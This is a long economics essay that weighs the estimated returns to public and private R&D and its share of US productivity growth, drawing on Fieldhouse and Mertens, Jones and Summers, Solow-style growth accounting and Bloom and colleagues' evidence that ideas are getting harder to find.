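Estimating the returns to public research requires a different design, because Congress sets its funding. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) had to rule out that research budgets rise because the economy is already doing well. They collected the yearly funding of five agencies from 1947 to 2019: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They found 257 large changes and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn the motive for each. They discarded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research in the 2009 stimulus. The changes they kept include Nixon's "war on cancer" and the response to Sputnik.

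They then followed productivity for 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier trends in productivity, research spending and the share prices of high-tech companies. In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, an increase in civilian research funding that raises the government's R&D stock by 1 percent has no clear effect on business TFP for several years, but raises it by about 0.2 percent after 15 years.

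Part of this gain comes from the universities, roads and water systems that state and local governments build in the same years. With that part removed, the elasticity is 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.15. The government's R&D stock is worth about 6 percent of GDP, so the return is:

0.11 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 1.8, or about 180 percent a year

*The Returns to Government R&D* estimates returns of 140 to 210 percent, before subtracting depreciation of about 16 percent. An earlier version had a wider range, from 150 to 300 percent. Even the lowest of these estimates is 14 times the 10 percent that BLS assumes for public research. Returns may be this high partly because 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research goes to basic science, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar.

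Fieldhouse and Mertens have also revised the share of growth that they attribute to public research. It was about a quarter of TFP growth in 2023, as in the summary by a Washington think tank, ITIF's *Govt R&D Appropriations Account for About One Quarter of Business Sector TFP* (2023). It is now about a fifth. The contribution varies by period:

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | From government R&D (points) | Share |
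|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 1970–89 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 2010–21 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 22% |

The revision barely changes Erdil and Barnett's sum, because they used 0.2 points for the years since 1990 and the new estimate is 0.19.

The table also qualifies the finding that private R&D had little to do with the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. TFP growth fell by one percentage point between the first two periods, and Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute 0.22 to 0.25 points of that to slower growth in government research.

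Their results for defence research are inconclusive, with estimated elasticities from −0.13 to 0.20. They count its contribution as zero, which may well be too low for the 1950s, when industry was still absorbing wartime inventions. The precision of the civilian estimate depends heavily on the space race, and without the years around 1960 the estimate is only marginally significant. The civilian elasticity is 0.18 if research never loses value and 0.09 if it loses value twice as fast as the official accounts assume. The 74 years of data contain few separate 15-year periods, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the stated one.

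With these estimates in place of the official return, the growth sum changes again. The gap between the social and private returns in Lucking and colleagues is 44 percentage points. Private firms' net additions to the R&D stock are worth about 0.7 percent of output a year, so spillovers come to about 0.31 points:

| | With the official 30% return (points) | With estimated returns (points) |
|---|---|---|
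| Private R&D, spillovers | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Private R&D, direct return | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| All R&D | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Share of labour productivity growth (1.9) | 27% | 33% |

This estimate is rough because it applies a return estimated on listed companies to BLS's own measure of the R&D stock. But if it is about right, spillovers and public research together account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points of TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett thought R&D was unlikely to explain a majority of that growth.

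### The average return on all research

Jones and Summers avoid the problem of tracing spillovers by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but every later advance arrives a year late, so income is lower by one year's growth from then on. The benefit for each dollar spent is therefore:

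benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research spending ÷ GDP)

US income per person grows by about 1.8 percent a year and research takes 2.7 percent of GDP. With a discount rate of 5 percent:

(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 13.3

A dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits, equivalent to a return of 67 percent a year. The spending figure includes failed projects and duplicated work, so the return already accounts for them.

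Jones and Summers then make less favourable assumptions, one at a time:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, without delay | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| The cost of all capital deepening counts as part of the cost of innovation | $4.00 |

If half of all productivity gains also came free through learning by doing, the last figure would fall to $2.00, which is still twice the cost.

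The method has two limits. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it covers all R&D together, so it can't show whether public research does better or worse than the average. The second limit matters more here. Jones and Summers start by assuming that research causes all growth, so their result can't be evidence of how much growth it causes. This also weakens a cross-check by Fieldhouse and Mertens. They calculate that if research as a whole returns 67 percent, civilian public research 171 percent and defence research nothing, private research must return 56 percent. That is very close to the 55 percent they take from Bloom and colleagues, but the 67 percent depends on the same assumption that research causes all growth.

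The formula is more useful in reverse. If R&D causes only a fifth of growth, as Erdil and Barnett think, the relevant growth rate is 0.36 percent:

(0.0036 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 = 2.7

Even on their own figure, an average dollar of research brings benefits worth $2.70.

### High returns and a small share of growth

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the return on research with its share of growth. Research that earns a high return will still account for little growth if a country does little of it. Net additions to the stock of government research, for example, earn a return of about 170 percent but are worth only about 0.11 percent of GDP, so government research contributes 0.19 percentage points a year to growth.

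Underinvestment is therefore one reason R&D's share of growth is small. Jones and Williams concluded from growth models and the statistical studies that R&D has a high social return, which implies that the United States does too little research. Comin disagreed and used a model they published in 2000 to argue that actual spending might be about right for society. Later evidence from tax credits and appropriations favours Jones and Williams.

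Erdil and Barnett, however, ask about R&D's total contribution to growth, and a high return on one more dollar settles little about that. With an elasticity of 0.11, doubling the government's R&D stock through civilian research would raise output by about 8 percent, far more than the upkeep of around 1 percent of GDP a year. But a tenfold increase would raise output by only 29 percent, and by then the return on a further dollar would have fallen from about 180 percent to about 24 percent. Doubling all labour, with an elasticity of 0.6, would raise output by 52 percent. The return on a further dollar can help a government decide whether to spend another billion on R&D, but estimating what AI will add to the economy requires the elasticities.

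The return might fall faster than this if extra researchers duplicate one another's work or if ideas get harder to find. But Jones and Summers suggest that, at least for modest increases in spending, the next dollar returns nearly as much as the average one because funders are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups barely predicted later returns. If funders can't rank projects, the ones they turn down shouldn't be much worse than the ones they choose. This is less plausible for a hundredfold expansion, when worthwhile projects, rather than money, would be in short supply.

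### Benefits outside GDP

All of these estimates measure benefits as output, but much research has other aims. Jones and Summers cite one broad estimate that about 30 percent of US R&D spending goes to medicine and health. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 47 years in 1900 to over 78 in 2018, but a retired person who lives ten years longer adds almost nothing to output per hour.

Economists value longer life by looking at what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. William Nordhaus used a fairly cautious figure of $3 million per life, in 1990 dollars, and found that Americans' yearly gains from living longer exceeded the measured growth in their consumption of goods and services. When Jones and Summers add such gains to their baseline, the benefit per dollar of research rises from $13.30 to between $15.80 and $31.90, depending on how much weight they give to health. They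 call these figures especially speculative.

Counting the value of longer life could change R&D's share of growth as well as its return. If longer life is worth as much each year as all measured productivity growth, and research is responsible for half of the gains in longevity, R&D's share of the combined gains would be 35 percent, even if its share of measured growth is only a fifth. The half is a guess, because research is hard to separate from other causes. Clean water, for example, saved a great many lives early in the twentieth century, and it required both Pasteur's germ theory and extensive piping.

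GDP also understates the value of new and better products. In 1996 a US government commission concluded that official statistics overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, and so understated real growth. It attributed 0.6 points of this to new goods and improvements in quality. Statisticians have since corrected part of the error. Trammell thinks the problem is more fundamental, because there may be no quantity of an old good that can replace a new one. Someone with an unlimited supply of horses might still be worse off than a middle-class American today, even though measured consumption could grow forever in an economy that produced only horses.

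These omissions matter most in judging the hopes that Erdil and Barnett were responding to. Amodei wrote mainly about curing disease and lengthening life, and a comparison based on output per hour would leave out most of those benefits. It would also leave out the benefits of American research to people in other countries, who use the same vaccines and machines, often many years later.

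## Immediate and underlying causes of growth

In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett count capital deepening as a source of growth separate from research. It supplies about half of US labour productivity growth, so the estimate of research's share depends heavily on whether firms would have bought the same machines and buildings if technology had stood still. The standard theory of growth implies they would have bought far fewer. If the investment that research brings about is counted as part of its contribution, research's share of growth rises from 21 percent to about 32 percent.

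### What a growth decomposition leaves out

Suppose a farm stops harvesting by hand and buys a combine harvester. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, mention one that harvested 2.6 million kilograms of corn in 12 hours. The farm's output per hour jumps, and a growth accountant attributes most of the jump to capital, because the farm now has much more of it per hour worked. But engineers also had to design the harvester, and someone had to pay to build it. The whole gain would disappear without either the design or the investment, so crediting each with everything that would be lost in its absence would explain 200 percent of the gain.

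A growth decomposition adds up to 100 percent because it measures only how much output the actual growth of each input added, with everything else held fixed. These contributions are the immediate causes of growth, which economists usually call proximate causes. The underlying causes are whatever made the inputs grow, such as inventions, saving habits, taxes or schools. *Total Factor Productivity: A Short Biography* (Charles Hulten, 2001) points out that growth accounting is not a theory of growth, because it does not explain why labour, capital and technology change. To work out how much slower growth would have been without research, one also needs to know how much people would have invested without it.

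### How better technology brings in more capital

Robert Solow published the simplest theory of this kind in 1956. People in his model invest a fixed share of output, and some capital wears out each year. Technology improves for reasons the model doesn't explain. If it stopped improving, each additional machine per worker would add less output than the one before, and eventually investment would be just enough to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers. Capital per worker would then stop growing, and so would output per worker.

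Suppose capital receives a third of income, investment is a fixed share of output, and a better technology raises TFP once, by 10 percent. Output and investment immediately rise by 10 percent, and capital starts to grow. The extra capital raises output and investment further, by smaller and smaller amounts, until capital and output are both about 15 percent higher. A growth accountant would credit TFP with 10 of those percentage points and capital with the other 5, although the better technology caused all of the growth.

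The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let Y be output, K capital, L hours worked, A TFP and a capital's share of income:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Dividing both sides by Y^a brings in the ratio of capital to output:

Y^(1−a) = A × (K/Y)^a × L^(1−a)

Dividing by L^(1−a), and then raising both sides to the power 1/(1−a), gives output per hour:

Y/L = A^(1/(1−a)) × (K/Y)^(a/(1−a))

This is the same production function in a different arrangement. It is useful because, in Solow's model, a one-off improvement in technology leaves the capital-output ratio K/Y unchanged in the long run. The A term therefore includes both the direct effect of better technology and the effect of the capital that follows it. In terms of growth rates:

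growth of output per hour = TFP growth ÷ (1−a) + [a ÷ (1−a)] × growth of K/Y

With a = 1/3, each point of TFP growth counts for 1.5 points. Erdil and Barnett's 0.4 points of TFP growth from R&D become:

0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points, and 0.6 ÷ 1.9 = 32 percent of labour productivity growth

The other sources of growth change too. The table assumes that a better educated and more experienced workforce contributes 0.15 points, the middle of the range left over in the original sum:

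| | Usual accounting (points) | Share | With induced capital reassigned (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 0.40 | 21% | 0.60 | 32% |
| Rest of TFP | 0.40 | 21% | 0.60 | 32% |
| Better educated and more experienced workers | 0.15 | 8% | 0.22 | 12% |
| Capital | 0.95 | 50% | 0.48 | 25% |

In Solow's model, steady technological progress explains only half of capital deepening. The other half reflects capital growing faster than output.

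Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare helped make this arrangement standard when they used it to compare countries in 1997. They credited productivity with the capital it attracts, and credited investment separately only where a country had more capital relative to its output. Hulten had proposed a correction with the same purpose in 1975. His correction raises TFP's share of US output growth between 1948 and 1966 from 34 percent, by the usual method, to 64 percent. That is a larger adjustment than the factor of 1.5 above. The size of the adjustment depends on how easily capital and labour can replace each other and on whether new technology favours one of them.

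The correction also affects the well-known finding, from several studies, that investment and additional labour drove East Asia's growth far more than TFP did. When Hulten and T. N. Srinivasan recalculated the figures for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from 1966 to about 1990, TFP's share of output growth rose from about a third to nearly half. The rest still came from a larger workforce and from capital that grew faster than output.

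### Technology inside the machines

In Solow's 1956 model, new technology improves old and new machines alike. A better way of organising shifts might do that, but the invention of the diesel engine did not improve steam locomotives already in use. Economists call progress that arrives only in new equipment "embodied" or "investment-specific". It can spread slowly because someone has to buy the equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) report in *Accounting for Growth* that the first diesel locomotive appeared in the United States in 1925, but diesels did not make up half of the locomotives in use until around 1951.

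Embodied progress is one reason the results of research can appear in the statistics as capital. Statisticians who adjust for quality record faster computers as more capital, so the gains to users, such as the banks in Sveikauskas's example, count as capital deepening even if they came from the computer maker's research. Only the computer maker's own gain appears as TFP.

More careful measurement of capital can shrink TFP without any change in what caused growth. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches measured inputs in much greater detail than earlier economists had, and found that TFP growth almost disappeared. Edward Denison replied that part of this result came from the years they had chosen and part from an adjustment for how intensively firms used their machines. After removing those differences, he found TFP growth was still well above zero.

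Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, used prices to separate progress in equipment from progress that affects all production equally. If equipment gets 4 percent cheaper each year relative to consumer goods, they infer that the economy is getting 4 percent better each year at producing equipment. They concluded that progress in equipment accounts for most of postwar US growth.

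Greenwood and Jovanovic show the sum. Equipment receives 17 percent of income and structures (buildings and the like) 13 percent, which leaves 70 percent for labour. Equipment prices fell by 4 percent a year relative to consumer goods, and general progress came to 0.38 percent a year:

progress in equipment: 0.17 × 4 ÷ 0.70 = 0.97 points

general progress: 0.38 ÷ 0.70 = 0.54 points

Dividing by 0.70 adds the induced capital, as before. They attribute 63 percent of growth to progress in equipment and 35 percent to general progress.

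Falling equipment prices show that equipment makers improved but not how, so they don't establish that research caused 63 percent of growth. Greenwood and Jovanovic describe three models in which equipment prices fall. The makers do research in the first, learn from producing in the second, and spend time mastering a better technology in the third. Falling prices are consistent with any mixture of the three.

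The 63 percent is also probably too high. Gourio and Rognlie (2020) found in *Capital Heterogeneity and Investment Prices* that most of the fall in investment prices comes from a few products. Computers became about 3,000 times cheaper relative to consumer goods after 1970, while the prices of many other machines hardly changed and those of buildings rose. Computers made up only 3.5 percent of investment spending, on average, but caused more than half of the fall in the overall price index. The index did not fall when computers, communication equipment and software were excluded.

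The result therefore depends on how much weight computers get. The usual index weights each product by annual spending, which exaggerates the importance of computers because firms replace them often. Gourio and Rognlie show that the right weight for long-run growth is the yearly cost of using each kind of capital, including interest, wear and loss of value. For 1970 to 2017, this reduces the contribution of cheaper capital goods from 0.52 to 0.21 percentage points a year, or from 44 to 18 percent of total growth of 1.19 points. Even with these weights, however, the share is about 60 percent for the years after 2005.

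Jones and Liu suggest that enormous progress in computing has had only a modest effect on growth because, when machines become much better at some tasks, those tasks take up a smaller share of spending, and growth depends more on the tasks that improve slowly. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since used a similar division into tasks for growth accounting.

Jones and Liu also show that national statistics reveal little about where progress happens. All progress in their model comes from capital, either because machines improve or because they take over tasks from workers. Yet the aggregate figures look as if workers had become more productive and machines had stayed the same. The capital share can remain constant because automation raises it and better machines lower it.

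### Investment that technology does not explain

The remaining growth in capital has many possible causes. People may save more, a government may cut taxes on investment, or the workforce may grow more slowly, leaving firms with fewer new workers to equip. The cost of capital goods also matters. Using data from many countries between 1996 and 2021, Choi and Lee (2026) found in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* that countries where equipment is expensive invest less in it, and that the same is true of structures.

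Choi and Lee estimate that in the United States since 1970, cheaper equipment has added 1.32 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, while more expensive structures have subtracted 0.50. The net gain accounts for 0.82 of the 1.46 points of annual growth in their model. They attribute about half of the rise in construction prices since 1996 to falling productivity in the construction industry. Gort, Greenwood and Rupert (1999), in *How much of economic growth is fueled by investment-specific technological progress?*, viewed the contribution of structures more favourably and attributed more than half of US growth to technological advance in equipment and structures together. The disagreement may come partly from the difficulty of measuring the quality of buildings. Choi and Lee calculate that accounting for unrecorded improvements could reduce the estimated loss from structures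 to about 0.25 points.

In their model, capital also affects research. Laboratories need buildings and instruments, and a richer economy can afford more of both. About 0.12 of the 0.50 points lost to expensive structures comes from slower research. An accounting that credits research with the capital it induces should also credit cheap capital with the research it induces. This would lower R&D's share somewhat, though the estimate suggests that the effect is small.

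The capital investment that new technology induces also has a cost. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that the United States spends about 20 times as much on putting new technologies to use as on research, counting equipment and training. Every user has to pay to adopt an invention that society paid to develop only once. Growth would have been slower without the research, and also without people's willingness to consume less so that they could buy the machines.

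### Much of TFP is not research

The factor of 1.5 applies to all of TFP growth, so it raises the contributions of better management, learning by doing and R&D equally. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* describes how Charles Jones divides TFP into the stock of knowledge and a second factor, M. The letter could stand for "misallocation" (people and capital not being where they would be most productive) or for the "measure of our ignorance", an old description of TFP. One of his examples is the decline of discrimination against women and black workers in higher-level jobs, which raised US output without any new technology.

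Even in industries that depend heavily on engineering, much of TFP growth can come from sources other than technical innovation. Hulten cites a 1981 study of US electrical machinery by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri. TFP in that industry grew by about 2 percent a year between 1960 and 1980, and they attributed 35 percent of this growth to technical innovation. Economies of scale explained 42 percent, and the costs of adjusting to new levels of labour and capital explained most of the rest. Earlier inventions may have enlarged the markets for electrical machinery, but that only shows how far back underlying causes can be traced.

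### How far the correction can raise R&D's share

The table applies the correction to different estimates of R&D's contribution. The last two rows add the direct return firms earn on their own research, and the last row also replaces the official 30 percent return with the higher estimates from spillover studies.

| Assumptions | Contribution of R&D (points) | Share of labour productivity growth |
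|---|---|---|
| Original sum, no induced capital | 0.40 | 21% |
| Induced capital, capital share of one third | 0.60 | 32% |
| Induced capital, capital share of 0.4 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Induced capital, with the larger adjustment that Hulten found for 1948–66 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Induced capital (one third) and direct returns | 0.78 | 41% |
| Induced capital (one third), direct returns and higher spillovers | 0.93 | 49% |

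The last two rows are slightly too high because the one-third share of income includes the return on R&D itself, and R&D capital should not be counted as capital that research induced.

The correction alone would make R&D the main source of growth only if R&D caused more than 0.63 of the 0.8 points of TFP growth, or nearly four fifths. The higher spillover estimates put R&D's contribution at about 0.5 points.

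Embodied technology could raise R&D's share further. Suppose that cheaper equipment caused all of the 0.48 points still attributed to capital after the correction, and that research caused half of the fall in equipment prices. R&D's share would then rise from 32 to 44 percent. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, it would reach about 57 percent. The increase is smaller there because direct returns already account for some of the 0.48 points. R&D can therefore account for most growth only if spillovers are large, research gets credit for all the capital that follows it, and laboratories rather than factory experience caused much of the progress in equipment. The evidence for large spillovers is fairly good, but the assumption that research caused half of the fall in equipment prices is a guess.

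Additional workers lead to more capital investment, just as better technology does, so including this investment does not change the comparison between labour and R&D that Erdil and Barnett use for AI. With a labour elasticity of 0.6, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 percent at first, and by 1 percent once capital has grown to match. An R&D elasticity of 0.12 rises to 0.2 in the same way, so labour has five times the effect of R&D in both cases.

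## Growth theory in which ideas set the long-run rate

Erdil and Barnett accept that long-run growth requires new technology, and the strongest theoretical case against their one-fifth figure starts from that point. More machines, more schooling and better use of talent can each raise income, but only up to a limit, whereas people may be able to keep finding new ideas indefinitely. Economists whose models use this premise attribute between half and two thirds of postwar US growth to ideas. However, they credit research with all the growth that the other factors in their models don't explain, so their figures can't show how much of that growth research caused.

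### Why ideas differ from machines

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, a property that economists call nonrivalry. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses the example of office workers to explain why this property makes ideas matter so much for growth. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that someone wrote once. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person.

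In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) based a theory of growth on nonrivalry, and the theory later won him a Nobel Prize. He argued that doubling every input, including the ideas, more than doubles output. He imagined a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. With a second factory and another 100 workers, it can make twice as many drives without any more design work. If it also doubles the design time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it produces three times the original amount of storage.

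These increasing returns are also why income shares can't measure what ideas contribute. A firm in a perfectly competitive market would spend all its revenue on its factory and workers, with nothing left to pay for the design. In Romer's model, inventors recover their costs because a patent lets them charge more than the cost of production. But the patent doesn't stop other inventors from studying the product and using what they learn to design a different one.

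In Romer's model, the number of new designs is proportional to both research effort and the existing stock of designs. A constant number of researchers therefore adds the same percentage to the stock every year, and growth continues forever at a constant rate. Romer conceded that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result". He chose it partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

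### The idea production function

If Romer's equation were right, doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Charles Jones, now at Stanford, objected that rich countries had greatly increased their research without growing any faster. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) he proposed a more general equation:

new ideas per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the existing stock of ideas, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for some researchers making the same discoveries. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to find twice as many ideas.

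The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones:

| Value of φ | Effect of a larger stock of ideas on each researcher | Growth if research effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Romer) | Finds more new ideas, in proportion to the stock | Constant |
| Between 0 and 1 | Finds more, but less than in proportion | Slows down |
| 0 | Finds the same number | Slows down faster |
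| Below 0 | Finds fewer | Slows down faster still |

To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by A:

growth rate of ideas = θ × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

This rate can stay constant only if R^λ and A^(1−φ) grow equally fast. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the second at (1−φ) times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives:

long-run growth of ideas = λ × growth of research effort ÷ (1−φ)

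Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2 and research effort grows by 3 percent a year. Ideas then grow by 3 ÷ 3 = 1 percent a year. If research effort suddenly doubles and then goes back to growing by 3 percent, the growth rate of ideas jumps to 2 percent. It then falls, because the faster ideas accumulate, the faster new ones become harder to find. By a formula in Jones's 2022 review, growth is halfway back to 1 percent after 14 years. In the long run, the stock of ideas is about 26 percent larger than it would have been without the doubling.

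In this example λ ÷ (1−φ), the long-run elasticity of ideas with respect to research effort, is one third, so 1 percent more research eventually produces about a third of a percent more ideas. In this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, growth comes from research, but research effort must keep increasing for growth to stay steady.

Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, gives a simpler illustration in which everyone is an inventor, population doubles every century, and each technological step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last. Civilisation then advances one step per century. If population stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the one before. In reality only a small fraction of people do research, and that fraction can rise for a long time. But it can't exceed 100 percent, so in the very long run research effort can keep growing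 only if population grows or machines take over researchers' work.

### Jones's accounts of US growth

Jones has used the theory several times to split past US growth into its sources. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) covers output per hour from 1950 to 1993. Since American firms also use foreign ideas, Jones counted scientists and engineers doing R&D in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Their number grew by 4.8 percent a year. Larger workforces account for 1.2 percentage points of that, and a rising share of workers in research (research intensity) accounts for the other 3.6.

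His 2022 account covers GDP per person since the 1950s and adds a better use of talent. It relies on a study that attributes 0.3 points of annual growth to declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. Growth averaged about 2 percent a year in both accounts:

| Source of growth | 1950–93, output per hour (points) | Since the 1950s, GDP per person (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.09 | 0 |
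| Education | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | – | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent | – | 0.3 |
| Rising research intensity | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Growth of population or workforce | 0.32 | 0.3 |

The last two rows add up to the contribution of ideas, which is 65 percent of growth in the first account and 50 percent in the second. Capital contributes almost nothing because Jones measures it relative to output, which counts the investment that ideas induce as part of the contribution of ideas.

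The education figures come from data on schooling and wages. Average schooling among American adults rose by about four years between 1950 and 1993, and Jones assumes that each year makes a worker 7 percent more productive. The research figures have a much weaker basis. For the 2002 account, Jones subtracted the other sources from total growth, which left 1.29 points for ideas. He then chose an elasticity of about 0.27 so that research growth of 4.8 percent would produce that amount. For the 2022 account, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, he assumed an elasticity of one third and workforce growth of 1 percent a year instead of using a count of researchers. He attributed about 0.3 points to the workforce and the rest of the 1.0 points to rising research intensity.

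Jones also tried to reconcile his results with the much smaller official estimate of about 0.2 points. He multiplied social returns of 20 to 50 percent by R&D spending of 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP to get 0.4 to 1.25 points. Adding induced capital raises the range to 0.6 to 1.87, which includes his estimate of 1.29. The official figure is lower mainly because it excludes federally funded research and accounts for knowledge losing its value, while Jones's range does neither.

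### Sources of growth that run out

On either account, more than 80 percent of postwar growth came from changes that can't continue forever. Schooling rose from about 7 years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s, but it has stopped rising for more recent cohorts. Reducing discrimination also stops adding to growth once employers no longer waste talent because of it. Jones says such changes have "level effects", meaning that they raise income without permanently raising its growth rate. That leaves only population growth as a lasting source of growth. With an elasticity of one third and population growth of 1 percent a year, incomes would grow by just 0.3 percent a year.

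The slowdown may already have begun. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, but by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. Birth rates in rich countries are also too low to sustain their populations in the long run. If the number of researchers shrinks indefinitely, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling and living standards stagnate.

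None of this has to happen soon. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of US inventors. Jones calculates that if development in China, India and other countries multiplies the number of researchers by three to seven, it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. He also considers AI that replaces researchers, in which case growth would no longer depend on population. Most models of AI research that improves AI are based on the same equation.

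### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that φ is below 1. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research is meant to improve, divided by the number of researchers. That number is usually calculated as R&D spending divided by the pay of highly skilled workers, so that higher salaries aren't counted as more research.

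Computer chips are the clearest case in the study by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. By the end of the period, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain that rate as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Bloom and colleagues also compared crop yields with public and private spending on improving those crops. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research on most of them grew much faster.

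For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Approvals showed little trend from 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then partly recovered, so the overall fall by 2014 was a factor of 5. Counting drugs ignores how useful each one is, so the paper also compares falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific publications on each disease. For listed companies, it compares research with growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker.

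The results hold under different ways of counting researchers. The table, from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, uses the cautious assumption that researchers' pay rises 1 percent a year faster than in the main analysis. The last column gives β, which equals 1−φ when λ is 1. The higher β is, the more each percentage improvement increases the difficulty of the next. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two measures of research on the same crop.

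| Case | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1 | 2.5 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8 | 0.2 |
| US farming | 1970–2007 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −8.9 or −5.2 | 6.4 or 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −2.4 or +2.3 | 1.8 or −1.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5 | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −10.1 | 1.0 |
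| Listed firms, by sales per worker | three decades | −3.4 | 0.8 |

One of the two measures for cotton is the only exception. According to Nintil, a blog about science and technology, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States in 2020 and reached a similar result.

Research can have a large effect even when research productivity is falling. Chip research grew by nearly 7 percent a year and chip density by 35 percent, so density rose about 5 percent for each 1 percent increase in research. For the economy as a whole, Jones puts β at roughly 3 in the main version of the data, which implies that the same elasticity is about a third. Erdil and Barnett take their figure of around 0.3 for the elasticity of output with respect to R&D from this estimate.

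Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to comparing each year's growth with the same year's researchers, because this ignores both the delay before research raises productivity and the gradual loss of old knowledge. The delay probably matters as little here as in the official accounts, and Bloom and colleagues do allow for a five-year delay in one of their chip measures. The loss of old knowledge is a more serious problem. If a growing share of farm research only protects existing yields from new pests, yields may rise slowly even though researchers find as many useful ideas as ever.

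A recent study of all patenting by US firms over 45 years, described in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), challenges the interpretation more directly. Patents per unit of R&D have risen, and output per worker still grows faster at firms whose patents grow faster. If patents are a good measure of ideas, the slowdown in growth must come from something other than a shortage of ideas. But they may not be, since changes in law and policy can make a patent granted in 2020 very different from one granted in 1980. Also, more than 70 percent of US corporate patents are in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of workers.

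### If research is not the only source

Erdil and Barnett object that these models attribute all TFP growth to research. The objection barely weakens the finding that research productivity has fallen. If research caused a constant half of TFP growth, its productivity would be half as high in every year but would have fallen at the same rate. Research's share of TFP growth would have had to rise many times over to cancel a fall of 4 percent a year for 85 years. The objection also seems not to apply to chip density, which has no obvious connection to better management in the wider economy.

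The elasticity of 0.3 is much more vulnerable because it assumes that all TFP growth comes from research. It is roughly the growth of ideas divided by the growth of research. If half of TFP growth comes from other sources, the same research produced half as many ideas, and the elasticity falls to about 0.16. Erdil and Barnett's rule that labour matters five times as much as R&D implies an elasticity of 0.12, so this assumption accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

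The same is true of Jones's growth accounts. In 2002 Jones considered the possibility that causes outside his model produced a quarter of growth, and found that education and rising research intensity still explained at least 60 percent. But education's share is fixed at 32 percent by schooling data, so the entire reduction comes out of the share from ideas, which drops from 65 to about 40 percent.

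Erdil and Barnett's figures imply that TFP growth, counting the capital it induces, accounts for about 64 percent of US labour productivity growth since 1988, close to Jones's 65 percent. The two sides hardly disagree about how much growth there is to explain. But Erdil and Barnett attribute half of TFP growth to R&D, whereas Jones attributed all of it to researchers in 2002 and set aside only 0.3 points for the better use of talent in 2022.

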